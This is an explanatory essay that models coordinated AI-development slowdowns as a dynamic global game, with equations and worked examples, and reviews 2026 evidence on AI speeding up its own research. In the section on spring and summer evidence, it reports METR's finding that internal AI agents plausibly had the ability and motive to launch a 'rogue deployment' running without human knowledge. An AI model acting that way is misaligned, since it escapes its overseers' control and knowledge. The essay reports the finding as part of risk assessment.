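# Dynamic Global Games and the Timing of Coordinated AI Slowdowns

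## Slowing down as a coordination game with uncertain evidence

A global game is a model of coordination in which no player knows exactly the fact that decides whether coordination will work. Each player sees a slightly noisy signal of that fact and uses it to guess both the fact itself and what the others, who have noisy signals of their own, will do. The economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced such games in 1993. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied them to currency crises in 1998, and others have since used them to study bank runs, debt crises and revolutions. In a dynamic global game, players can act more than once and learn as they go. The theory is relevant to whether AI developers could slow down together, and on what evidence, a question they discussed publicly during 2026.

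In January of that year, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that a slightly slower pace than he expected might be good, so that society could get the transition right, but "that would require some coordination". The Forum published a transcript. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, in remarks quoted by the AI policy newsletter Transformer in *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*: "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." When the moderator told Amodei that he could just slow down, he replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement in which "they slow down and we slow down" would be very hard to enforce. In a different session, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate for a pause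 if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces an account in which his answer began "I think so".

### The game when everyone knows the critical mass

*Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) sets out the one-shot game that most applied work uses. Speculators decide whether to attack a currency peg, for example, and the peg collapses if enough of them do. Applied to AI, developers decide whether to slow down, and the race ends if enough of them do. This application is an inference, because the paper is about financial and political crises.

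There is a large number of developers, each a tiny part of the whole. Each chooses once, at the same moment as the rest, to slow or to race, which leaves out both repeated attempts and evidence that arrives in stages. Write A for the share that slows. The race as a whole slows if A is at least θ, the critical mass. The payoffs are:

| | Enough slow (A ≥ θ) | Too few slow (A < θ) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 − c | −c |
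| Race | 0 | 0 |

The number c lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much a developer gives up by slowing. Only the difference between the two actions affects a developer's choice, so the payoffs from racing are set to zero and the top row gives how much better or worse slowing is than racing. A developer that puts probability p on enough others slowing expects p(1 − c) − (1 − p)c = p − c from slowing, so it slows if p is at least c.

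Now suppose that θ is 0.4 and that this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. If all developers slow, A is 1, the race slows, and each developer gains 1 − c, so none wants to race instead. If all of them race, A is 0, and a developer that slowed alone would lose c without slowing the race, so none wants to slow. Both outcomes are equilibria for every θ above 0 and up to 1, and which one occurs depends only on what the developers expect each other to do.

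Outside that range, the outcome does not depend on expectations. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) applies the game to coups d'état and calls a coup inevitable when θ is zero or less and impossible when θ is above 1. A race with θ below zero would slow whatever the developers chose, perhaps because of a binding law or a shortage of chips. A race with θ above 1 would continue even if every developer in the group slowed, because somebody outside the group would not slow. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning of such a case, in which Chinese projects that have not slowed "will pull ahead" if companies in democracies slow by more than their lead.

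Slowing down is a coordination game only because the entry 1 − c in the table is positive. Transformer described the executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, which is a different game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by racing even when everyone else has slowed, so both entries in the top row are negative and no evidence about θ would change anyone's behaviour. The Davos remarks fit either game, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers that all slow rather than that all race. The two games differ in what a developer would do once its rivals had slowed, and neither man was quite asked that.

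*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from the same remarks and gives a condition for telling the cases apart. In its model, two firms advance a technology whose hazard rate, the chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends all profits, is known and does not fall as the technology advances. When a firm's rival has stopped at the same level, the firm carries on if the proportional growth in its profits from going slightly further exceeds the hazard rate, and the problem is competition. Once the hazard rate exceeds that growth, the firm prefers to stop if its rival stops too, and the problem becomes one of coordination. The table above therefore applies only later in a race, when developers already think the danger is high relative to what a little more progress would earn them.

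### Adding noise

Suppose next that nobody knows θ exactly. All developers share a normal prior belief about θ, with mean z and variance 1/α. Each then sees a private signal x, equal to θ plus a normal error with mean zero and variance 1/β, drawn independently for each developer. The numbers α and β are precisions, so higher values mean less noise. A low signal is encouraging because it suggests that a slowdown needs few participants.

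For some signals, a developer's best choice doesn't depend on what it expects the others to do. If its signal is so low that it assigns probability c or more to θ ≤ 0, it slows even if it expects nobody to join. If its signal is so high that it assigns probability less than c to θ ≤ 1, it races even if it expects everybody else to slow. These two sets of signals are called the dominance regions. They may be very unlikely, but the argument works only if they exist.

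Between them, a natural candidate is a threshold strategy of slowing if and only if the signal is at or below some cutoff x̂. Two conditions determine x̂.

Start with the race. Given the true θ, the share of developers that slow is the share whose signals fall at or below x̂, which is Φ(√β(x̂ − θ)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This share falls as θ rises, so it equals θ at exactly one point, θ̂. Below that point enough developers slow, and above it too few do:

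θ̂ = Φ(√β(x̂ − θ̂))  (1)

Then take a single developer. After seeing x, it believes that θ is normal with precision α + β and mean (βx + αz)/(α + β), an average of its own signal and the shared prior, weighted by their precisions. It slows if the probability that θ is at or below θ̂ is at least c. At the cutoff it must be indifferent:

1 − Φ(√(α + β) · [(βx̂ + αz)/(α + β) − θ̂]) = c  (2)

Solving (1) for x̂ gives x̂ = θ̂ + Φ⁻¹(θ̂)/√β. Putting this into (2) and rearranging leaves one equation in one unknown:

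√β · Φ⁻¹(θ̂) − αθ̂ = √(α + β) · Φ⁻¹(1 − c) − αz  (3)

The right-hand side is a fixed number. The left-hand side runs from minus infinity to plus infinity as θ̂ goes from 0 to 1, so there is always a solution. There is only one if the left-hand side never turns downwards on the way. Its first term is flattest at θ̂ = 1/2, where its slope is √(2πβ), and the second term pulls the slope down by α. So the solution is unique whatever the prior mean exactly when √(2πβ) is at least α, or

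β ≥ α²/(2π)

This is the uniqueness condition that Angeletos and colleagues state. They add that when it holds, no equilibrium of any other form exists either.

### Why precise shared information undoes uniqueness

Better information can make behaviour harder to predict, depending on whether it is private or shared. When private signals are precise compared with the prior, a developer near the cutoff knows θ fairly well but has little idea whether its signal is higher or lower than most. It cannot be confident that the others will slow or that they will race, so neither expectation is self-fulfilling. When the prior is precise and the private signals are poor, developers hardly move from their shared initial belief. Each can roughly work out what the rest think, and the game approaches the common-knowledge case, which has two equilibria. The uniqueness condition depends on the square of the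 prior's precision, so if that precision doubles, private precision must quadruple to keep the outcome unique.

The condition fails, for example, when c = 0.5, z = 0.5, β = 1 and α = 5, because uniqueness would need a β of about 4. Equation (3) then has three solutions, at θ̂ of roughly 0.007, 0.5 and 0.993. Given the same evidence, the race might slow for almost every θ at which a slowdown is feasible, or for almost none.

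Some people in the industry want more common knowledge. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing automated AI development. One signer, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination. He meant the need for mechanisms, not the value of θ. Still, the model gives a reason for mixed feelings about common knowledge in general, because when it is common knowledge that a slowdown is feasible, both a joint slowdown and a race that everyone regrets are self-sustaining.

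### A worked example

With α = 1, β = 1, z = 1 and c = 0.5, developers expect beforehand, on average, that a slowdown would need all of them. The uniqueness condition holds easily, since 1 is greater than 1/(2π) ≈ 0.16. Because c is one half, equation (2) requires the average of the cutoff signal and the prior mean to equal θ̂, which gives x̂ = 2θ̂ − 1. Equation (1) then becomes θ̂ = Φ(θ̂ − 1), so θ̂ ≈ 0.217 and x̂ ≈ −0.57.

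So the race slows only if θ is below about 0.22. If θ is 0.1, about 25 percent of developers see signals low enough to slow, which is more than the 10 percent required. If θ is 0.3, about 19 percent slow, which is less than the 30 percent required. Under the prior, there is a 50 percent chance that θ is 1 or less, in which case a slowdown by everyone would work. But the race slows with a probability of only 22 percent. In the remaining 28 percent of cases, a slowdown is feasible and would benefit everyone, but it fails because too few developers are confident enough that the others will slow.

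In the same example, the dominance regions rule out every other pattern of behaviour. A developer with a signal below −1 slows no matter what. Every developer can therefore infer that the race slows at least when θ is below 0.13, which makes slowing the better choice for any signal below −0.74. Repeating the step moves the bound to −0.64. From the other side, a developer with a signal above 1 races no matter what, which makes racing the better choice above 0.28, then above −0.12. The two bounds converge on −0.57. This reasoning is demanding, and players must also expect one another to follow it. Baker and colleagues note that Heinemann found only limited support for the theory's predictions in laboratory experiments.

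More precise private evidence raises the threshold considerably. It is 0.48 when β is 100, and it approaches 1 − c, here 0.5, as β grows without limit. This happens because the terms in α in equation (3) become negligible for very large β, leaving Φ⁻¹(θ̂) = Φ⁻¹(1 − c), so the threshold depends only on the cost of slowing and no longer on the prior. The outcome also changes abruptly near the limit, where almost every developer slows if θ is 0.49 and almost none does if θ is 0.51. Even with such precise evidence, every slowdown that needs more than half of the developers fails.

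Better private evidence does not always help, though. If the prior mean were 0 instead of 1, so that developers began optimistic about coordination, the threshold at β = 1 would be 0.78, and more precise signals would lower it towards 0.5.

### What the translation to AI developers assumes

The game assumes that slowing is a strategic complement, meaning that it becomes more attractive as more companies do it. The public record supports this assumption better for large steps than for small ones. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, observed that the leading companies could in theory slow at any time, yet their proposals depended on mutual collaboration and to some extent on regulation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, unilaterally committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators but left limits on the rate of progress to industry-wide coordination.

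But by the end of November Anthropic had gone further without waiting for anyone. It delayed the training of its latest model by at least six weeks, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report on the announcement. The company also said it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The six-week delay evidently did not need a critical mass, but the slowdown of a year or two that Amodei's September essay hoped for may well need one, and the single cost c cannot represent both.

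The assumption that players are many and small is harder to defend. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes AI development as a choice between restraint and advance by a large and growing number of actors, but it includes universities, open-source communities and states among them, and acknowledges that they may not share one payoff model. Berkowitz counted four biggest labs. If those four had equal weight, any one of them could slow the race by itself for θ up to 0.25, and the equilibrium in which all race would disappear over that range even if everyone knew θ. Carlsson and van Damme's original games had only two players, so the basic logic does not require many players, though the numbers above do. The labs are also not interchangeable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the more advanced firm's technology sets the hazard, so it matters whether the leader has slowed, which a count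 of slowed labs would not show.

The largest gap is that signals in the game are about θ, how many must slow, while evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is mostly about how dangerous the race is. Baker and colleagues separate the two by replacing the single cost c with a benefit b from taking part in a successful attempt and a loss k from taking part in a failed one. A participant then needs a probability of success of at least k/(b + k), and this fraction replaces c in the analysis. With very precise private signals, the threshold becomes b/(b + k).

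News of greater danger raises b, since a joint slowdown averts more harm. If b and k are both 1, the limiting threshold is 0.5; if b doubles, it rises to 0.67. But the same news may raise k. When AI accelerates research, a lead becomes more valuable, and each month of slowing alone sets a developer further back. If b and k both double, the threshold stays at 0.5. If b doubles and k triples, it drops to 0.4, and the developers are less likely to slow than before the news. The same evidence can support both Amodei, who gives faster progress as his first reason for slowing, and *Pacing the Frontier*, which points to the intense pressure on each company not to slow that acceleration unilaterally.

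The analysis so far assumes that everyone sees b and k. If developers instead have private signals of the danger itself, the game may still be a global game, but only under conditions that Baker and colleagues take from Morris and Shin. One condition is that each action is best in some extreme states, whatever the others do. There is some sign of this at the dangerous end. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Another condition is that the case for slowing never weakens as the danger grows. This may fail if acceleration raises the prize and the risk together. A developer might slow on moderate evidence of danger, race on stronger evidence because the prize had grown faster than the danger, and stop only when the evidence was overwhelming. No single cutoff describes that behaviour, and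 the uniqueness result does not apply to it.

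## How evidence of AI acceleration reaches developers in stages

In the one-shot game, every developer receives its signal at the same moment, and the errors in those signals are independent. In 2026, evidence that AI was speeding up its own development arrived in stages. Each company saw its own unreleased models first. Outside evaluators saw some of the same material weeks or months later, and everyone else then got a conclusion, often without the data behind it. The unknown is the strength of the acceleration, which affects the stakes b and k much more than the critical mass θ.

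### Spring and summer

Much of the outside evidence came from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. Between 16 February and 16 March it ran a pilot assessment of AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to the companies' most capable internal models. It published the results in May as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge. That finding is about danger, so a developer could accept it and still have no view on whether AI was accelerating research.

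The public evidence on speed itself was poor in spring. Anthropic argued in its February Risk Report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey of how staff used them. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The survey's sample was small, its questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a no. METR based its own agreement on evidence from after the release of the model, Claude Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests. It also objected that Anthropic's argument had missed the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially well before automating it fully.

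By the summer Anthropic was publishing figures from inside the company. In one internal test, each new model tries to make training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reported that the speedup had risen from roughly three times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, with a model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported more broadly that engineers were contributing eight times as much code as before. The company added that this almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity, since it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in a July piece, listed in METR's *Notes*, that under standard economic assumptions the eightfold rise implies that coding agents alone had more than doubled individual researchers' output. Both claims can be right, in which case the true gain is between two and eight times.

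The public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence accurately reported the central estimate, but a rival who read it would learn only that the factor was below two, while Anthropic's own view was closer to about two, perhaps more.

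The delay before publication also mattered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Outsiders could not read this assessment until 5 November, sixteen weeks later.

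### The autumn evidence

OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated research intern. The term has no agreed definition, so rivals could not easily compare the achievement with their own measurements.

Evidence from October pointed the other way. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion from two case studies and argued that most evaluations cover only narrow tasks whose results are easy to check. These findings are strong evidence against full automation but weaker evidence against acceleration, because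 AI that cannot yet choose good experiments may still greatly speed up the people who choose them.

The most detailed look inside a company, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November. METR staff had spent eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not try the models themselves. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Some observers had expected much less, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

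The judgment rested partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The answer depends heavily on how one analyses it:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier trend | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main analysis, with internal models | about 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Brinsa |
| Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 | Brinsa |
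| Other labs' models included | 1.4 | Lorica |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, from the system card for a Haiku model | about 1.7 | Mowshowitz |

METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and it subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the October acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's own staff had said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work, but they had no consensus on AI's share of the acceleration. People who see the acceleration from the inside can therefore still lack a precise signal of it.

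Observers disagree about how much of this an outsider could have worked out from released models alone. Mowshowitz thought the public data were consistent with Anthropic making one jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise keeping to its old pace, but that data on the internal models ruled this out. The blogger nostalgebraist disagreed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), arguing that the ordinary public index already shows Anthropic's trend steepening in late 2025, much as OpenAI's did in 2024 when reasoning models arrived. Developers train these models to work through problems at length, using reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards good answers. On nostalgebraist's account, each company's pace doubled once, and Anthropic's may simply have doubled later.

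Some public evidence supports the 2024 part of this. Epoch AI found an acceleration around the time reasoning models appeared, though one of its four metrics showed none. METR also acknowledged that a slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could exaggerate the later rise. If reasoning training arrived late, Anthropic's faster pace should stay roughly constant, whereas if AI is accelerating its own development, the pace should keep rising. METR thought the newer internal models made a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump, but a lasting change is compatible with both explanations.

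### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Companies usually keep such data private. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this.

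Two days later, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), writing for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. The data cover 13 models, with loss measured on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so if the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year before the change and 14 percent a year after it. The fit leaves out OpenAI's latest internal model.

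A loss that falls seven times faster does not mean AI is progressing seven times faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, noted that GPT-4o and o3 also have about the same loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. So the factor of seven compares 2026 with a period in which loss hardly moved while the models improved a great deal.

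The reason it hardly moved is disputed. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. If so, the steep fall should end when the backlog runs out. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little held-out text to test on. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR returned to the question on 5 December and suggested that differences in how well models use additional output might explain why OpenAI's loss breaks its trend while two broader capability indices do not.

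Anthropic published its own loss curve within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, its chief science officer called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and said he was responding in kind (Kaplan, 2026). Outsiders can compare the paths of the companies' curves, but not easily their levels, because companies split text into units differently and train on different data.

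Meanwhile, the public measures were becoming less informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's tests of public models in November, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In the model's terms, public evidence may become less precise just as the fact it concerns becomes more important.

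### Which parts of a signal developers share

Suppose a company's models are improving twice as fast as before. Some of the speed-up may come from AI's help with research, which any developer with similar models would also get. The size of that help is the common fact that all developers want to estimate. Other causes are specific to the company. One Anthropic employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up there, and at OpenAI the biggest factor may have been fixing pretraining. A company that mistakes such local causes for AI's contribution will overestimate the common fact, and its rivals will make different mistakes. The global-game model reasonably represents these mistakes as independent errors.

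Developers also make shared errors, which the basic model leaves out. They test their systems on similar benchmarks, which consist mostly of tasks with clear answers. If progress on these tasks exaggerates progress in research, every developer overestimates the acceleration at once. Independent errors average out across many developers, so the share that slows follows the truth fairly closely, but a shared error remains and could lead them all to slow or all to race. A shared error doesn't act as a public signal, because developers can all make it without knowing that the others have.

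METR's estimate of about two has that effect, because every developer could read it on 5 November and assume that the others had too. But the model also assumes that the players agree on what a public signal means, and developers could easily disagree about an estimate that ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic can check the figure against evidence that nobody else may see, and OpenAI and Google can check it against their own records, so each has a different private reason to believe or doubt it.

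Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Rivals therefore know that important evidence exists, but not whether it supports the case for acceleration. Mowshowitz took METR to be implying that the redacted evidence made a stronger case for acceleration than the public evidence. But METR itself said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain about it.

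OpenAI's release made more private evidence public because it contained data as well as a conclusion. But it covered only one stage of training, while the internal records that METR saw at Anthropic also included RL metrics, estimates of how much AI sped up the work, and forecasts for a future model. A developer may now know roughly how fast a rival's pretraining is improving but very little about the rest.

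### What developers and governments did in response

In the model, a slowdown attempt is a date at which some developers slow in the hope that enough others will. The first important policy change of the year went in the opposite direction, when Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February. Its later position, according to Tom's Hardware, was that it would slow or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would change who leads but have no wider effect. In the game, by inference, a commitment to pause unilaterally creates a dominance region, where the company stops regardless of its rivals. Dropping the commitment shrinks that region, so more of the company's behaviour depends on what it expects rivals to do. Amodei's later statement that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely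 suggests that some of the region remained.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by staff, showed each company that many people at the others shared the concern. It was not an attempt at a coordinated slowdown, because its signers could not slow their employers by signing it.

When Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, he had seen months of internal evidence that the public had not. He wrote that he had become convinced over the last few months and dated the faster progress to "roughly this summer", which fits METR's later judgment that the July models had plausibly crossed the warning threshold. Readers had to wait almost eight weeks for METR's assessment, so in September they had to decide how far to trust someone who had more information than they did and whose company might gain or lose from his proposal.

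The essay came a few days after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) listed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among the supporters of a voluntary slowdown. Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026) reported that leaders of other large AI companies had joined the call. The companies did not set a start date, however, and Anthropic kept accelerating. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) noted that Amodei had made his appeal midway through the period in which METR measured the doubled pace. Several executives would welcome a joint slowdown, but it was still unclear whether any of them would begin one.

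The US Treasury Secretary replied that the United States could not pause. Unlike most of the evidence from 2026, this reply bears on θ. If the government will not restrain companies that refuse to slow down, a slowdown depends on voluntary participation, and a larger share of developers must take part. The White House Accord that leading companies signed at the end of September changed this little. Altman described it as an agreement to establish standards and best practices for safety. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Hiring auditors does not slow development, though it may improve what developers know about one another.

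Pachocki's November article addressed pace more directly. As Kaplan summarised it, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. This is pacing in the strict sense, because the permitted speed depends on progress in safety. Altman hoped that the field would agree to such limits. Kaplan wanted to collaborate on shared measures but saw drawbacks in basing limits on loss. Lorica reported two of Anthropic's worries, that companies would have an incentive to get more out of RL, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the wait to find better ways to train. A company could then accelerate while keeping to the limit. Both articles discuss a rule for the future, so neither was a slowdown attempt.

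Anthropic's delay in training its latest model, announced in late November, fits the definition best. The company gave up something real for a stated period, in view of its rivals, but did not need them to follow. Even if the delay counts as an attempt, it was small, and a rival's failure to match it would be only weak evidence about whether that rival would join a slowdown of a year or two.

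## How a failed attempt to slow down changes beliefs and brings back multiple equilibria

Suppose several companies slowed down for a year, hoping the rest would follow, and the rest did not. Everyone would then know that this many companies were too few, which they had not learned from any benchmark. The one-shot game leaves out this learning because it ends after a single choice. Angeletos and colleagues let players try again and learn between attempts. They found that several equilibria can return even when private signals are precise enough to leave only one in the one-shot game. Applying their results to AI developers is again an inference.

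### The rules of the repeated game

The game runs over dates t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the critical mass θ stays fixed. At each date, every developer chooses whether to slow, with the same payoffs as before. If the attempt succeeds, the game ends. Otherwise, it continues to the next date.

Before each choice, every developer gets a new private signal of θ with an independent error. It can summarize its signals so far in one average, x, weighted by their precision. The precision of x at date t is β_t, the sum of the precisions of all the signals up to then. Angeletos and colleagues assume that β_t grows without limit and meets the one-shot uniqueness condition, β_t ≥ α²/(2π), at every date. If developers could act at only one date, there would be a single equilibrium whichever date that was, so any multiplicity must come from acting repeatedly.

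Developers see only whether the race is still on, not who slowed or how many did. Each is too small for its choice to affect the outcome or what the others learn, so it loses nothing by considering only the current date's payoff. The paper considers only equilibria in which a developer is more willing to slow when its signal is lower.

### What everyone learns from a failure

The first date is the same as the one-shot game. In the running example (α = 1, z = 1, c = 0.5 and β₁ = 1), the race slows if θ is at most 0.217. If the race is still on at the second date, every developer is certain that θ is above 0.217, certain that the others are certain, and so on. This lower bound on θ is called the floor, and it can rise after a later failed attempt but never falls.

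The floor removes the dominance region, where developers slow down regardless of what the others do. After the failure, everyone is certain that a slowdown needs more than a fifth of the developers to succeed, so no signal is low enough to justify slowing down alone. If each developer expects nobody else to slow down, nobody does. There is therefore always an equilibrium in which developers attempt a slowdown at the first date and never again.

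How much the floor rises depends on how bold an attempt everyone expected. If developers were ready to slow on fairly weak evidence and the race still continued, θ must be high. If only the most confident were ready to slow, a failure rules out much less. One developer's willingness to slow encourages the others at the same date, but it can discourage them at later dates, because a bolder attempt makes the next one harder if it fails.

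### When a second attempt is possible

Write f for the floor and θ̂ for the threshold of a possible new attempt, so that the attempt works if θ is at most θ̂. The cutoff signal follows from θ̂ as in the one-shot game:

x̂ = θ̂ + Φ⁻¹(θ̂)/√β_t

The belief of the developer at the cutoff has changed, though. If it ignored the failure, it would think that θ was normal with precision β_t + α and mean m = (β_t x̂ + αz)/(β_t + α). But it knows that θ is above f, so it discards everything below f and scales up the rest. Its probability that the attempt works is

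P = 1 − Φ(√(β_t + α) · (m − θ̂)) / Φ(√(β_t + α) · (m − f))  (4)

The numerator is the probability that θ is above θ̂, and the denominator is the probability that it is above f. An attempt with threshold θ̂ can be part of an equilibrium if P equals c. To turn this into an equation in θ̂ alone, put the expression for x̂ into m and define

a = (√β_t · Φ⁻¹(θ̂) + α(z − θ̂)) / √(β_t + α)

The condition becomes

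Φ(a) / Φ(a + √(β_t + α) · (θ̂ − f)) = 1 − c  (5)

In the one-shot game, the denominator is 1, and under the uniqueness condition P falls steadily as θ̂ rises, so it equals c exactly once. With a floor, P first rises with θ̂ and then falls. The table gives P in the running example, where a developer slows only if P is at least 0.5.

| Threshold θ̂ of the attempt | No earlier failure, β = 100 | After the failure, no new evidence (β = 1) | After the failure, β = 100 |
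|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

An attempt with a threshold just above the floor works only if θ falls in the narrow gap between the two, so the developer at the cutoff thinks it is unlikely to succeed. A higher threshold raises P by widening the gap, but it also requires participation from developers with higher signals, which are evidence that θ is high. Eventually the second effect outweighs the first, and P falls.

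The middle column shows why a failed attempt can prevent a second one. Without new evidence, the developer at the cutoff never gives a second attempt more than about a 20 percent chance of success, however many others it expects to join. Better private evidence reduces the failure's effect on beliefs. A developer whose precise signals put θ near 0.38 would already have thought a value below 0.217 very unlikely, so it learns little from the failure.

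### Building every equilibrium

Equation (5) involves the past only through the floor, which makes it possible to build all the equilibria one date at a time:

1. At the first date, solve the one-shot game. Its threshold becomes the floor.
2. At the next date, look for solutions of equation (5) above the floor.
3. If there are none, nobody slows and the floor stays where it is.
4. If there are some, either pick one, which becomes the new floor if the attempt fails, or let nobody slow and keep the old floor.
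5. Repeat for every later date.

Each sequence of choices in the fourth step is a different equilibrium. Angeletos and colleagues prove that this procedure yields every equilibrium of the kind they consider and that at least one always exists. A new threshold is always below the one-shot game's threshold at the same β. With very precise signals, that upper limit is 1 − c, or 0.5 in the example.

After the first failure, equation (5) has no solution until β reaches about 48. At that point, the typical error in a developer's private estimate has shrunk from 1 to about 0.14, which takes about 48 signals if each is as precise as the first. Equation (5) has two solutions at β = 50, 0.38 and 0.43, and they move further apart as β rises, to 0.30 and 0.48 at β = 100.

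The lower solution is unstable. Suppose developers are about to attempt a slowdown at β = 100 with a threshold of 0.30, and slightly more than expected are willing to join. The developer at the new cutoff gives the attempt more than a 50 percent chance of succeeding, so others want to join too, and the threshold rises to 0.48. If slightly fewer than expected are willing, others drop out until no one is left. In practice, developers therefore make either a large attempt or none.

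### A race that needs 35 percent

Let θ be 0.35. At the first date 18 percent of developers slow, which is too few, and the race goes on. Nobody slows again in any equilibrium until β reaches about 48. At β = 50 both possible thresholds lie above 0.35, so an attempt at that date would work. Suppose that the developers let the date pass and reach β = 100. Any of the following can then happen:

- Nobody slows, and the race continues.
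- The developers try with a threshold of 0.30. About 15 percent slow, the attempt fails, and no other is possible until β reaches about 117.
- The developers try with a threshold of 0.48. About 89 percent slow, and the race slows with them.

The critical mass, the costs and the evidence are the same in every case. Only the developers' expectations of one another differ.

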